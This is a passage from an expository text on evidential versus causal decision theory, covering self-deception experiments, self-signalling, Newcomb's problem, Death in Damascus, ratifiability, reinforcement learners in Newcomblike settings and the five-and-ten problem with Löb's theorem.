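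Most students denied that they had tried to change their times. The clearest figures come from a secondary account by the website Dinámicas Grupales, according to which 9 students admitted trying. About 20% of those 9 thought they had the healthier heart, compared with about 60% of those who denied trying. A Stanford University News Service release also reports that the few who admitted it trusted the diagnosis less. But the numbers are small, and if the percentages stand for 2 of 9 students and 17 of 29, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

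The students seem at first to have been following EDT. Suppose that half of all people have the healthier heart, and that without trying, 70% of people with the healthier heart last longer on the second trial, compared with 30% of the others. Let the healthier heart have a value of 100 and the extra discomfort a value of −5. Then the desirability of lasting longer is 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65, and that of not lasting longer is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

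But those percentages describe people who weren't trying, so the reply about impulse and calculation from the kitten case applies here too. Unless a healthy heart also makes it easier to hold on deliberately, a student's credence that she has one should stay at 0.5 whatever she does. Holding on is then worth 45 and taking her arm out is worth 50, so an evidentialist who understood her own motive would have no reason to hold on. Most of the 9 students who admitted trying seem to have realized this, but only after they had shifted their times.

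### What the deniers believed

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying were deceiving themselves. They used a definition by the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim, in which a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs at once and has a motive for being unaware of one. On this account, such a student believed she had not tried to change her time, but was unaware that she also believed she had.

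Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, grants that many students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need to suppose that the students who sincerely denied trying believed, at any level, that they were trying. A student's desire for a healthy heart and her belief that a longer time would be evidence of one are enough to explain why she held on. Mele compares her to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, while believing that she only wants to be a lawyer. He also finds it plausible that, as Quattrone and Tversky suggest, the denial came so easily because most people think they cannot control their pain threshold, so a change in it seems like something that has happened to them.

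If Mele is right, the experiment is weaker evidence that people choose as EDT says they should. EDT ranks acts that an agent regards as her options. A student who thought that her arm hurt less the second time saw the longer time as a measurement rather than a choice.

*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) describes this mistake in causal terms. A person can treat her act as an intervention, which she imposes on the situation, or as an observation, from which she can learn about the act's causes. In Pearl's notation, the student should use P(healthy | do(longer)), which is her prior credence of 0.5, but she uses P(healthy | longer), which is 0.7. Sloman and colleagues reasoned that she can confuse the two only if her situation is vague enough to fit both descriptions. They tested this in four experiments in which participants tracked dots on a screen. Participants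 deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it was precise.

*Effort denial in self-deception* models how people use this room by supposing that a person divides her belief between two explanations of her act, that she chose it freely and that something outside her conscious control produced it. Let w be the weight she gives to the second explanation. With the figures used above, her credence that she has a healthy heart after lasting longer is 0.7w + 0.5(1 − w), or 0.5 + 0.2w. This is 0.68 if w is 0.9 and 0.52 if w is 0.1. Nobody can measure how much of a minute in cold water was effort, so she has some freedom to pick a higher w and be more confident that her heart is healthy.

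In the first experiment reported there, women changed their pain tolerance in the direction that indicated good skin in future, but claimed the opposite when they judged their own effort. This supports the cold-water result with a different trait and counts against the simplest evidential explanation, in which people knowingly pick the act that would be the best news.

### Self-signalling

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec have modelled the motive behind such choices since the 1990s. In their self-signalling model, an act has two kinds of utility. Outcome utility comes from what the act causes, and diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain a person gets from what she learns about herself by doing it. She chooses the act with the highest total.

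In one standard example, a former smoker is thinking of having just one cigarette. *A Response to Prelec* discusses this case alongside that of a Calvinist tempted to commit a single sin. Suppose the cigarette would give her 3 units of pleasure. She thinks the odds are even that she is over her habit. Being certain that she was over it would be worth 10 units to her, and lower credences are worth proportionally less. She knows that when people give no thought to what their choice reveals, 90% of those who are over the habit refuse a cigarette, as do 30% of those who aren't.

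If she accepts these figures as given, refusing raises her credence that she is over the habit to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and smoking lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. Refusing is then worth 7.5 and smoking is worth 1.25 + 3 = 4.25, so she refuses.

She may then notice that she refused in order to reassure herself. Someone who was not over the habit would have refused for the same reason, so she learns nothing from refusing and her credence should go back to 0.5. She may still refuse, because refusing is worth 5 and smoking would be worth only 4.25 if she still saw it as a bad sign. But refusing has become a kind of ritual that she feels bound to perform even though it no longer makes her more confident. If the cigarette were worth 4 to her, she would smoke it.

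The total in this model looks like Jeffrey's formula, but the smoker gets her diagnostic utility from a belief that her act causes. A causal theorist who values peace of mind can therefore refuse the cigarette too. An evidentialist values actually being over the habit, whether or not she ever enjoys thinking so. One could separate the two motives by offering the smoker a drug that would make her forget what she had chosen. If she wanted reassurance, she would no longer have a reason to refuse the cigarette, but an evidentialist who still took the figures at face value would. Quattrone and Tversky's students all remembered how long they had lasted, so their behaviour fits either motive.

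### One vote among millions

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment comes closer to a deliberate choice. They asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes by graduate students, describes the design. The participant supports one of two parties, each with 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters are independents. Some participants read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out at the higher rate would win.

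More participants said they would vote when they had read that turnout among supporters would be decisive. A single vote has the same causal effect whether or not this is true, but it is a sign of which party will win only if it is true.

Suppose that victory would add 10,000 to a supporter's utility, that voting subtracts 5, and that her vote has a one in a million chance of settling the result. The causal value of voting is then 0.01 − 5 = −4.99, so she should stay at home according to causal decision theory. But if her voting raises her credence in victory from 0.50 to 0.51, because people like her tend to decide as she does, voting has an advantage of 100 − 5 = 95 under EDT, and she should vote.

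That rise of 0.01 is justified only if she believes she shares with her fellow supporters some trait that affects turnout and that her opponents lack. Supporters of the other party are also deciding whether to vote, and may be reasoning the same way. If her decision is as good a sign of their turnout as of her own side's, it is no evidence about who will win.

The participants' other answers suggest a different explanation. According to the notes, those who read that turnout would be decisive were also more likely to think that their own decision would affect whether other supporters voted. Someone who acts on that belief is mistaken about causes, and a causal theorist who shared it might vote too. The answers are hard to interpret, though, because a participant who says that her decision would "affect" others may only mean that they would decide alike. Another objection, from Wikisum, is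 that people may not act in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire.

### When the other player's move is unknown

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or competes. Competing pays a player more whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both compete. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that many participants competed when they knew the other player had competed and when they knew the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know what the other had done.

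This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an act knowing that some event has happened, and would also choose it knowing that it hasn't, you should choose it when you don't know whether it has. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. A player who considered each one would notice that competing is better in both cases.

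An evidentialist could produce the same pattern without overlooking anything. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both compete, and if only one competes, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If r is the probability that the other player makes the same move as she does, cooperating has an expected value of 3r and competing has an expected value of r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r. Cooperating is better when r is above two thirds. Once she knows the other player's move, her own is no longer evidence about it, and she gains 1 by competing. She is like the agent who would take only the opaque box but would take both if she could see inside.

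The choices alone cannot show that real players think strangers are so like them. A sense of fairness fits the pattern less well, because a fair-minded player should be most willing to cooperate with someone she knows has cooperated. *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* suggests that players may value what they learn about themselves from their choices. This explanation also fits poorly, since repaying a known cooperator would seem to be at least as good a sign of a generous character as cooperating without knowing what the other player did.

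Shafir and Tversky also gave participants a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program made the prediction, and most took only one box. Fairness cannot explain this choice, because participants owed the program nothing. They may have reasoned evidentially, or they may have vaguely felt that their choice could still influence the box, even if they would deny this when asked. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the program's accuracy and checking whether people switch to two boxes near the level of accuracy at which EDT does.

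### From what people do to what they should do

Evidential reasoning therefore explains people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma and with the computer's boxes fairly well, but explaining the cold-water experiment seems to require that people were also mistaken about their own motives. Even much clearer results would not settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey's theory belongs to normative decision theory, which concerns how agents ought to decide, so experiments on how people do decide can't show whether they are right to aim at good news. Ahmed's defence of EDT includes a chapter on self-signalling, but it too is an argument about how people should decide.

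Calling the behaviour irrational also takes a side between evidential and causal decision theory. Shafir and Tversky count cooperation as an error when the other player's choice is unknown, because it breaks the sure-thing principle. But Jeffrey's objection to the argument for disarmament applies to that principle too, since an evidentialist accepts it only when the act is no evidence about the event. If a player has good reason to think the other will probably do as she does, she can reject the principle in this case and cooperate. If she has no such reason, her cooperation is a mistake under both theories.

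## Death in Damascus

An agent who accepts the sure-thing principle can take both of Newcomb's boxes without asking what she is likely to do, because taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. The principle doesn't help when neither act is better in every state. The causal value of each act then depends on how likely the states are and, if her choice is evidence about the states, on what she expects to choose.

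The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which retells an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

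Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, and that a person dies if and only if the book names the city where that person will be. Suppose Death filled in the book earlier by predicting where the agent would go, and his predictions are right with probability 0.9 whichever city she chooses. Survival is worth 1 to her and death 0.

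| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

### Two calculations

If she stays, there is a 0.9 chance that Death is in Damascus, so des(stay) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. By the same reasoning, des(flee) = 0.1. The evidentialist gets these values from Death's record alone, whatever she expects herself to do.

The causal theorist needs a probability for where Death is now. Let q be her credence that she will stay. Then P(Death in Damascus) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, and the causal values are

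- U(stay) = 0.9 − 0.8q
- U(flee) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If a causal agent is 80% sure that she will stay, fleeing is worth 0.74 to her and staying is worth 0.26. If she is 80% sure that she will flee, the values are reversed. The advantage of staying is 0.8 − 1.6q, where q is her credence that she will stay, so it is positive when q is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. She can't rank the cities until she has predicted her own choice, and any confident prediction gives her a reason to do the opposite. If Levi were right that she has no credence about her own choice, she couldn't assign a value to either city.

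The evidentialist is indifferent between the cities, but she would stay where she is if travelling made her even slightly worse off. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and the journey subtracts 1, so EDT recommends staying. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues for a rival to EDT and causal decision theory but agrees with EDT here. In its version Death is never wrong, so the agent will die in either city and is better off avoiding the journey.

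### A coin that Death cannot foresee

If the agent has a coin whose result Death cannot predict, she can decide to flee on heads and stay on tails. Wherever Death is waiting, she will go to the other city half the time, so tossing the coin has an evidential value of 0.5. Under EDT she should toss it, and should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 units of value to do so. Death has no way to punish people who let chance decide, unlike Nozick's predictor, which left the box empty for them.

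The coin also has a causal value of 0.5, but one of the cities always looks at least as good to the causal theorist. When q is 0.8, she prefers Aleppo, at 0.74. When q is 0.5, all three options are worth 0.5, so she might toss the coin if it were free but would not pay for it. In the *Functional Decision Theory* version, where survival is worth $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 for a 50% chance of survival. Ahmed raised a similar objection in 2014.

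When q is 0.5, she values each city at 0.5. But she also believes that Death is 90% likely to be wherever she goes, so her credence that she will survive is only 0.1. The causal theorist can explain the mismatch by saying that the 0.1 is how likely she thinks she is to survive, while the 0.5 is what each act would achieve given her present beliefs about where Death is, and that only the 0.5 should guide her choice.

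Evidentialists will point out that people who toss the coin survive five times as often as those who don't. Two-boxers could answer a similar argument by saying that most of them faced an empty box and could not have won the million. That answer doesn't work here, because everyone has one safe city to go to. Causal theorists prefer to compare people in the same state, but that comparison also favours the coin. If half of those who don't toss it stay and half flee, then when Death is waiting in Damascus, one in ten of them survives, compared with half of the coin-tossers.

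### Letting the credences settle

Khan says that Gibbard and Harper accepted that CDT gives unstable advice in this case and thought this was the right result. *Functional Decision Theory* describes several ways a causal agent's deliberation might end. She could insist that she is staying while she rides to Aleppo, keep revising her beliefs until Death arrives, or stop after some number of revisions and act on whatever she then believes. She could also reach a state of uncertainty that further reflection does not change. Causal theorists have worked mostly on this last idea.

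In the causal form of Skyrms' law of motion, the agent's credence in an act rises while that act has the higher causal value. Suppose that in each round of deliberation q changes by a quarter of the current advantage of staying. If she starts at 0.8, fleeing is better by 0.48, so q falls to 0.68. It then falls to about 0.61, then 0.56, and continues to approach 0.5. If q instead changed by 1.25 times the advantage in each round, it would swing between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

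According to Huttegger, Joyce holds that the agent should wait for her credences to settle because a choice is fully rational only if she makes it with all the information available to her. Someone who leaves for Aleppo because it is worth 0.74 has overlooked the easily knowable fact that she is now leaving for Aleppo.

Once q reaches 0.5, Skyrms' agent is undecided, because she can only stay or flee. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius recommend a mixed act, in which the agent chooses each city with its equilibrium probability. Khan explains that in Joyce's theory she can perform this act if she has a chance device. In that theory, she may also go straight to either city, since both have the same causal value at that point. The mixed act gives her an even chance of survival if Death can't foresee the device's result, but her chance is still only 0.1 if he can, as he might with a pseudorandom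 number.

Making the journey costly changes the equilibrium. With a cost of 0.1, fleeing is worth 0.8q, and the two acts are equally good when q is about 0.56. In Khan's own version, Death is right 99% of the time. She gives the equilibrium probability of fleeing as 0.474, though her payoffs seem to imply about 0.449. On either figure, the causal agent pays for a camel almost half the time.

Khan found that Huttegger's deliberating evidentialist, whose acts gradually stop being evidence of where Death is, usually doesn't reach the same equilibrium. Khan adds the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays to the probability that he is there if she flees. If the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed, the agent ends up certain that she will stay when the total starts above 0.9, and certain that she will flee when it starts below 0.9. When Death is equally reliable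 in both cities, the total is 1, so she stays, as she would have without deliberating.

### The Psychopath Button

EDT has no strong preference between the cities, so a causal theorist may not be worried that CDT has trouble choosing. In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published a case, quoted in *Egan and Agents*, in which EDT gives a clear answer that most people share. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die.

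Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 overall, but 0.9 on the supposition that he presses. Then

- des(press) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89
- U(press) = 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5

Under EDT the agent should leave the button alone, and under CDT he should press it. Egan thought pressing it would be irrational. *Egan and Agents* reports informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory, which strongly supported Egan's view.

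Evidentialists can use this case to answer Lewis's old complaint that they follow an ostrich's policy of "managing the news", because someone who gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign does nothing to prevent the evil it indicates. But Paul would be behaving like an ostrich if he ignored the evidence that pressing would give him, because that evidence is about what pressing would do. The infected woman gains just as much from petting the kitten as a healthy woman would, whereas pressing would reveal the fact that determines whether Paul gains or loses by it.

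The causal theorist can ask Paul to think for longer. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath, given that he doesn't press, is 0.03. His overall credence of 0.05 then implies a credence of about 0.02 that he will press. Pressing looks better at first, so he becomes more confident that he will press, and therefore more confident that he is a psychopath. When his credence that he will press reaches about 0.07, his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1/11 and the two acts have equal value. CDT with deliberation therefore doesn't simply require Paul to press. But if both acts are permissible at the equilibrium, it doesn't forbid pressing either, and anyone who shares Egan's reaction will find that too lenient.

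*Egan and Agents* argues that CDT goes wrong with the button and that EDT goes wrong in medical cases, such as one in which a condition causes both migraines and a craving for chocolate. It proposes a modified EDT in which the agent first asks whether treating her acts as evidence would mislead her. If the woman with the kitten is infected, the thought of leaving it alone will falsely reassure her, and if she is healthy, the thought of petting it will falsely alarm her. She knows before she chooses that one of these thoughts must mislead her, so she should use the same probability of infection for both acts. She then pets the kitten.

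A psychopath who imagined himself refraining would be falsely reassured too, so the evidentialist needs a reason not to apply the amendment to Paul. The obvious reason is that being a psychopath affects what pressing would cause, whereas being infected doesn't affect what petting causes. But giving this reason adds a causal distinction to her theory.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey added his own amendment in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, in a section called "Ratifiability". Skyrms explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that problems like Newcomb's had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value isn't always the one to choose. Jeffrey wanted to deal with those problems within his own system.

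He did so by separating the decision to perform an act from the performance. Someone may decide to take one box and then, through a slip or a last-minute change of mind, take both. Let D(a) be the proposition that the agent has finally decided on act a. For every act b that she might still perform, she calculates

des(b | D(a)) = Σ P(s | D(a) and b) des(b and s).

Act a is ratifiable if no other act has a higher value than a on the supposition D(a) that the agent has decided to do a. An agent who chooses only ratifiable acts judges her options by the beliefs she expects to have once she has decided.

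Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% reliable about what people decide but cannot predict when they will fail to act as they decided. Then, given the agent's decision, the probability that the box is full is the same whatever she goes on to do.

| Supposed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

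Whether the agent supposes that she has decided on one box or on both, taking both looks better to her. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and Jeffrey reaches the causal theorist's conclusion without mentioning causes.

The result depends on what the predictor predicts. Suppose he foresees which boxes people will actually take, even when they slip and fail to carry out their decision. Then, whatever the agent has decided, the evidential value of taking one box is still $990,000 and that of taking both is still $11,000. One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, even though the predictor put the money in the box before she chose. Jeffrey later acknowledged that his ratifiability test fails in some cases.

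*Functional Decision Theory* describes a case designed so that the evidence depends on what the agent actually does. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter. It says that he has written because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 when she reads the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she does. An evidentialist therefore pays, although paying does not affect whether she has termites. She would still pay even if she took it as given that she had finally decided to, since a last-minute refusal would still mean termites. Eells's tickle defence doesn't help her either, because she can know her beliefs and desires perfectly and still not know whether she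 has termites.

Requiring choices to be ratifiable also creates a problem in cases like Egan's. If Paul supposes that he has decided not to press, he is 97% sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. If he supposes that he has decided to press, pressing is worth −89. Neither choice is ratifiable, so an evidentialist who accepts the requirement can no longer say that Paul obviously shouldn't press the button. She has the same problem with the two cities if Death predicts decisions, because once she supposes that she has decided on one city, the other is worth 0.9.

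Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, argues that sound arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory. The two versions of Newcomb's problem suggest why. The ratifiability test recommends taking two boxes only if the decision screens off the act from the prediction, and the natural reason to require this is the belief that the act can't influence what is in the box.

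### Jeffrey's later answers

In the later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey tried to express the difference between a cause and a symptom through changes in an agent's probabilities. In the kitten case, the woman starts with a credence of 0.5 that she is infected, and 0.8 on the supposition that she pets the kitten. If she thought that petting caused infection, the 0.8 would stay fixed as she made up her mind to pet, and her credence that she was infected would rise from 0.5 towards 0.8. If she thinks that petting is only a symptom, her credence that she is infected should stay at 0.5 as she makes up her mind, so the conditional probability has to fall from 0.8 towards 0.5 as she becomes certain that she will pet. She can then compare the expected utility she would have after each decision, which is −4 if she pets and −5 if she doesn't.

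Newcomb's problem does not fit this pattern. The agent is supposed to trust the predictor however she makes up her mind, so her probability that the box is full, given that she takes one box, stays at 0.99. On Jeffrey's account, this means she treats her choice as a cause of the box's contents, but in the story it is not a cause. In *Subjective Probability* (2004), his last book, Jeffrey concluded that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem. He compared it to Escher's staircase, on which every step goes up but the climber returns to where he started.

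According to Joyce, Jeffrey's reasoning was that an agent in Newcomb's problem has so much evidence of a correlation between her acts and the state of the world that she can't see her choices as causing outcomes, and so can't see herself as choosing freely. Levi had also denied that the problem is a proper decision, but his reason was that it gives the agent probabilities for her own acts. Joyce thinks Jeffrey was mistaken, because an agent who makes up her mind creates new evidence about what she will do, and this can outweigh any correlation she knew about beforehand. He concludes that she can regard herself as free and that Newcomb's problem remains a counterexample to EDT.

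On Jeffrey's last answer, EDT would recommend neither one box nor two, which would leave the agent without advice. She may agree that her beliefs don't fit together as a chooser's should, but she will still take one box or both. Likewise, someone who has met Death in Damascus will still either stay or leave.

### Machines that learn in Newcomb's problem

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied computer programs that face such problems repeatedly. The programs estimate the average reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In these environments, the rewards depend on both the action and the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For example, careful driving may look best for a self-driving car in tests where other drivers don't know how the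 car will behave, but once they learn that it never takes risks, they may start cutting in front of it.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the program one-boxes (takes only the opaque box) with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so once the program's estimates are accurate, its estimate for two-boxing is always higher. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when the program always one-boxes. A program that learns to take both boxes earns 5 instead of 10.

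Bell and colleagues prove that, in general, if a program comes to choose only the actions with the highest estimates, and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available given that policy. The policy corresponds to Jeffrey's decision and the action to the performance. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the policy, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, as it was when Jeffrey's predictor tracked decisions. They note that if the predictor instead forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task. One-boxing would then earn more on average, and a program of the same kind should learn to one-box.

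In Death in Damascus, the agent gets a reward of 10 for surviving, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Choosing the cities with equal probability is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 5. Some agents can never reach this policy. A common design chooses the city with the higher estimated reward almost every time and tries the other, for example, 1% of the time. Such an agent switches cities when its estimate for one falls below its estimate for the other, but Death switches too. Death therefore nearly always chooses the same city as the agent, whose average reward is only about 0.2.

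Programs that make their choices more random when the estimates are close can do better. Bell and colleagues tested such programs on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the programs reliably found it if their randomness decreased slowly enough. This resembles the equilibrium that Skyrms and Joyce describe, except that the programs reach it by trial and error. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these programs provably never settle on a policy. Simulations suggest that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the program's policy, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning.

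A ratifiable policy can still be a bad one. Suppose two players with the same policy get 2 each if both choose a and 1 each if both choose b. Always choosing b is ratifiable, so programs might choose b and get 1 each instead of 2.

One way to avoid these failures is to estimate the value of whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier researchers had usually studied such learners and found that they come to choose whatever has the highest evidential value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that compares policies directly, scoring each by its worst expected result across a set of hypotheses to which it can't assign probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 10 and 1. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α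 on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α. The program took one box whenever α was above 0.55. They say the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus.

Aryal and colleagues gave this program all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and none of the uncertainty its worst-case rule is meant to handle. It took one box because it evaluates policies, and it switches between one box and two at the same predictor accuracy as an evidentialist would. They maintain that their program takes one box for the right reason and that an evidentialist misunderstands the causal structure of the problem. Their experiment with Newcomb's problem can't support that claim, because an evidentialist would have made the same choices.

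## The five-and-ten problem

The learning programs in those experiments discover an action's reward by trying it. An agent that knows its own program could instead deduce what it will do before it acts. This self-knowledge causes trouble even in a choice with no hidden information. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to contrast two kinds of agent. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can consider what each button press would lead to. An embedded agent represents itself as part of the world it predicts, so its choice of bill is a fact about that world. If it can work out that it will take the $5, it knows that it won't take the $10, but to choose well it still has to know what would happen if it did.

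### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a short program that can inspect its own code and the code of its world. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though taking the 10 would pay more.

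These sentences use "if" as formal logic does. "If p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. For an agent that takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and "if I take the 10, I get a million" are both true.

Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
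2. The agent's search will find it, or another proof in which x is greater than y, and the agent will take the 5.
3. The world then pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true too.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself, so it can prove the fourth line. Showing that S has a proof also requires a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can also prove S.

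Löb's theorem is surprising, because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove "if S has a proof, S is true" for every sentence S. *Math for AI safety* (2026) relates it to Gödel's better-known second incompleteness theorem. If S is a contradiction, the quoted sentence amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove its own consistency can also prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's result.

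So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every line of it is correct. The fault is in the agent's design, which treats a true "if" sentence as information about what would happen if the agent took the 10. Searching longer does not help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

One could redesign the agent to consider proofs from shortest to longest, accept any proof about what each act pays, and then take the better act. It would take the 10 in this simple world because very short proofs show that each bill pays its face value. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly lengthen when the world's code becomes more complicated. If the code computes the same payoffs in a less direct way, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

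Updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that the agent would have committed to in advance. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out that, in his version of the problem, the agent must also know the order in which it searches for proofs. Otherwise it can't get from "there is a proof that the 10 pays nothing" to "that is the proof I will act on".

Limited computing power doesn't remove the problem by itself, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The same reasoning can also have good results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of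 this program cooperate, and they do so only because each finds a proof that the other will.

### Certainty about one's own act

EDT uses conditional probabilities, and P(s | a) does not become 1 merely because a is false. But if the agent is certain that she won't perform a, P(s and a) and P(a) are both zero, so the ratio that defines P(s | a) is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, where an ideal reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If such a reasoner knows her own program, and the program determines what she will do, she is certain of her act before she has compared it with the alternatives.

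*Functional Decision Theory* describes an evidentialist called Eve who faces Newcomb's problem already certain of what she will choose. The paper's version of EDT leaves out acts of probability zero. If Eve is certain that she will take one box, she can't assign a value to taking both, so she takes one. If she is certain that she will take both, she takes both and probably leaves with $1,000. Either way, her belief about herself is correct. An evidentialist with any doubt about her choice would have valued taking one box at $990,000. Spohn observed in 1977 that one can make such an agent do anything by choosing her initial beliefs. Eve will even take $1 instead of $100 if she starts out certain that she will.

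Eve can also avoid a loss by being certain of what she will do. An evidentialist normally pays the $1,000 when she gets the letter about termites, but Eve refuses if she gives paying a probability of zero. *Functional Decision Theory* objects, citing Joyce, that somebody else must then have worked out the best act and given Eve the belief that she will perform it. If evidential decision theory depends on this, it can hardly guide her choice.

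Levi's weak thesis requires every option to be a serious possibility for the agent, so it implies Eve has no decision to make in these cases. This doesn't help someone who has built a machine that takes the $1.

### Being almost certain

The usual defence of EDT is that nobody should be completely certain of her own acts. A cosmic ray might strike Eve's brain and make her take the $100 after all. *Functional Decision Theory* replies with a case in which anyone affected by a ray must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If Eve almost always takes the $1, then she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, and in those cases she loses $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, and she is right about what happens when she takes the $100.

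Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between act A, which is worth 5, and act B, which is worth 10 if the agent chooses it deliberately. The agent always chooses A, but once in 1,000 decisions a malfunction makes it do B instead, which is worth −10 because of the damage. Its self-model gives B a probability of 0.001 and attributes B only to malfunctions. So des(A) = 5 and des(B) = −10, and the agent chooses A. Over the next 10,000 decisions, it will do B about ten times and get −10 each time, as the self-model predicts.

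Only a little more doubt would free it. Let x be the probability it gives to choosing B deliberately. Then

des(B) = (10x − 10 × 0.001) / (x + 0.001),

which is above 5 when x is above 0.003. If the agent thought it had a 0.4% chance of choosing B on purpose, B would be worth 6 and the agent would choose it. It would then come to expect B of itself and attribute A to malfunctions. That self-model would be accurate too, but the agent would average about 10 per decision instead of 5. The agent's initial beliefs determine which of the two patterns it falls into.

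On the tickle defence, the agent should notice that it isn't malfunctioning. It would then need the value of B given no malfunction, but its self-model gives zero probability to B without a malfunction, so that value is undefined. In the kitten case, knowing herself better led the evidentialist to the causal answer. Here, self-knowledge turns the agent's near-certainty about its choice into certainty, which brings back the 0/0 problem.

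*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar trap for a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Suppose the richest trader bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the 10. The agent believes the market price and takes the 5. The bet was conditional on taking the 10, so it is void. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

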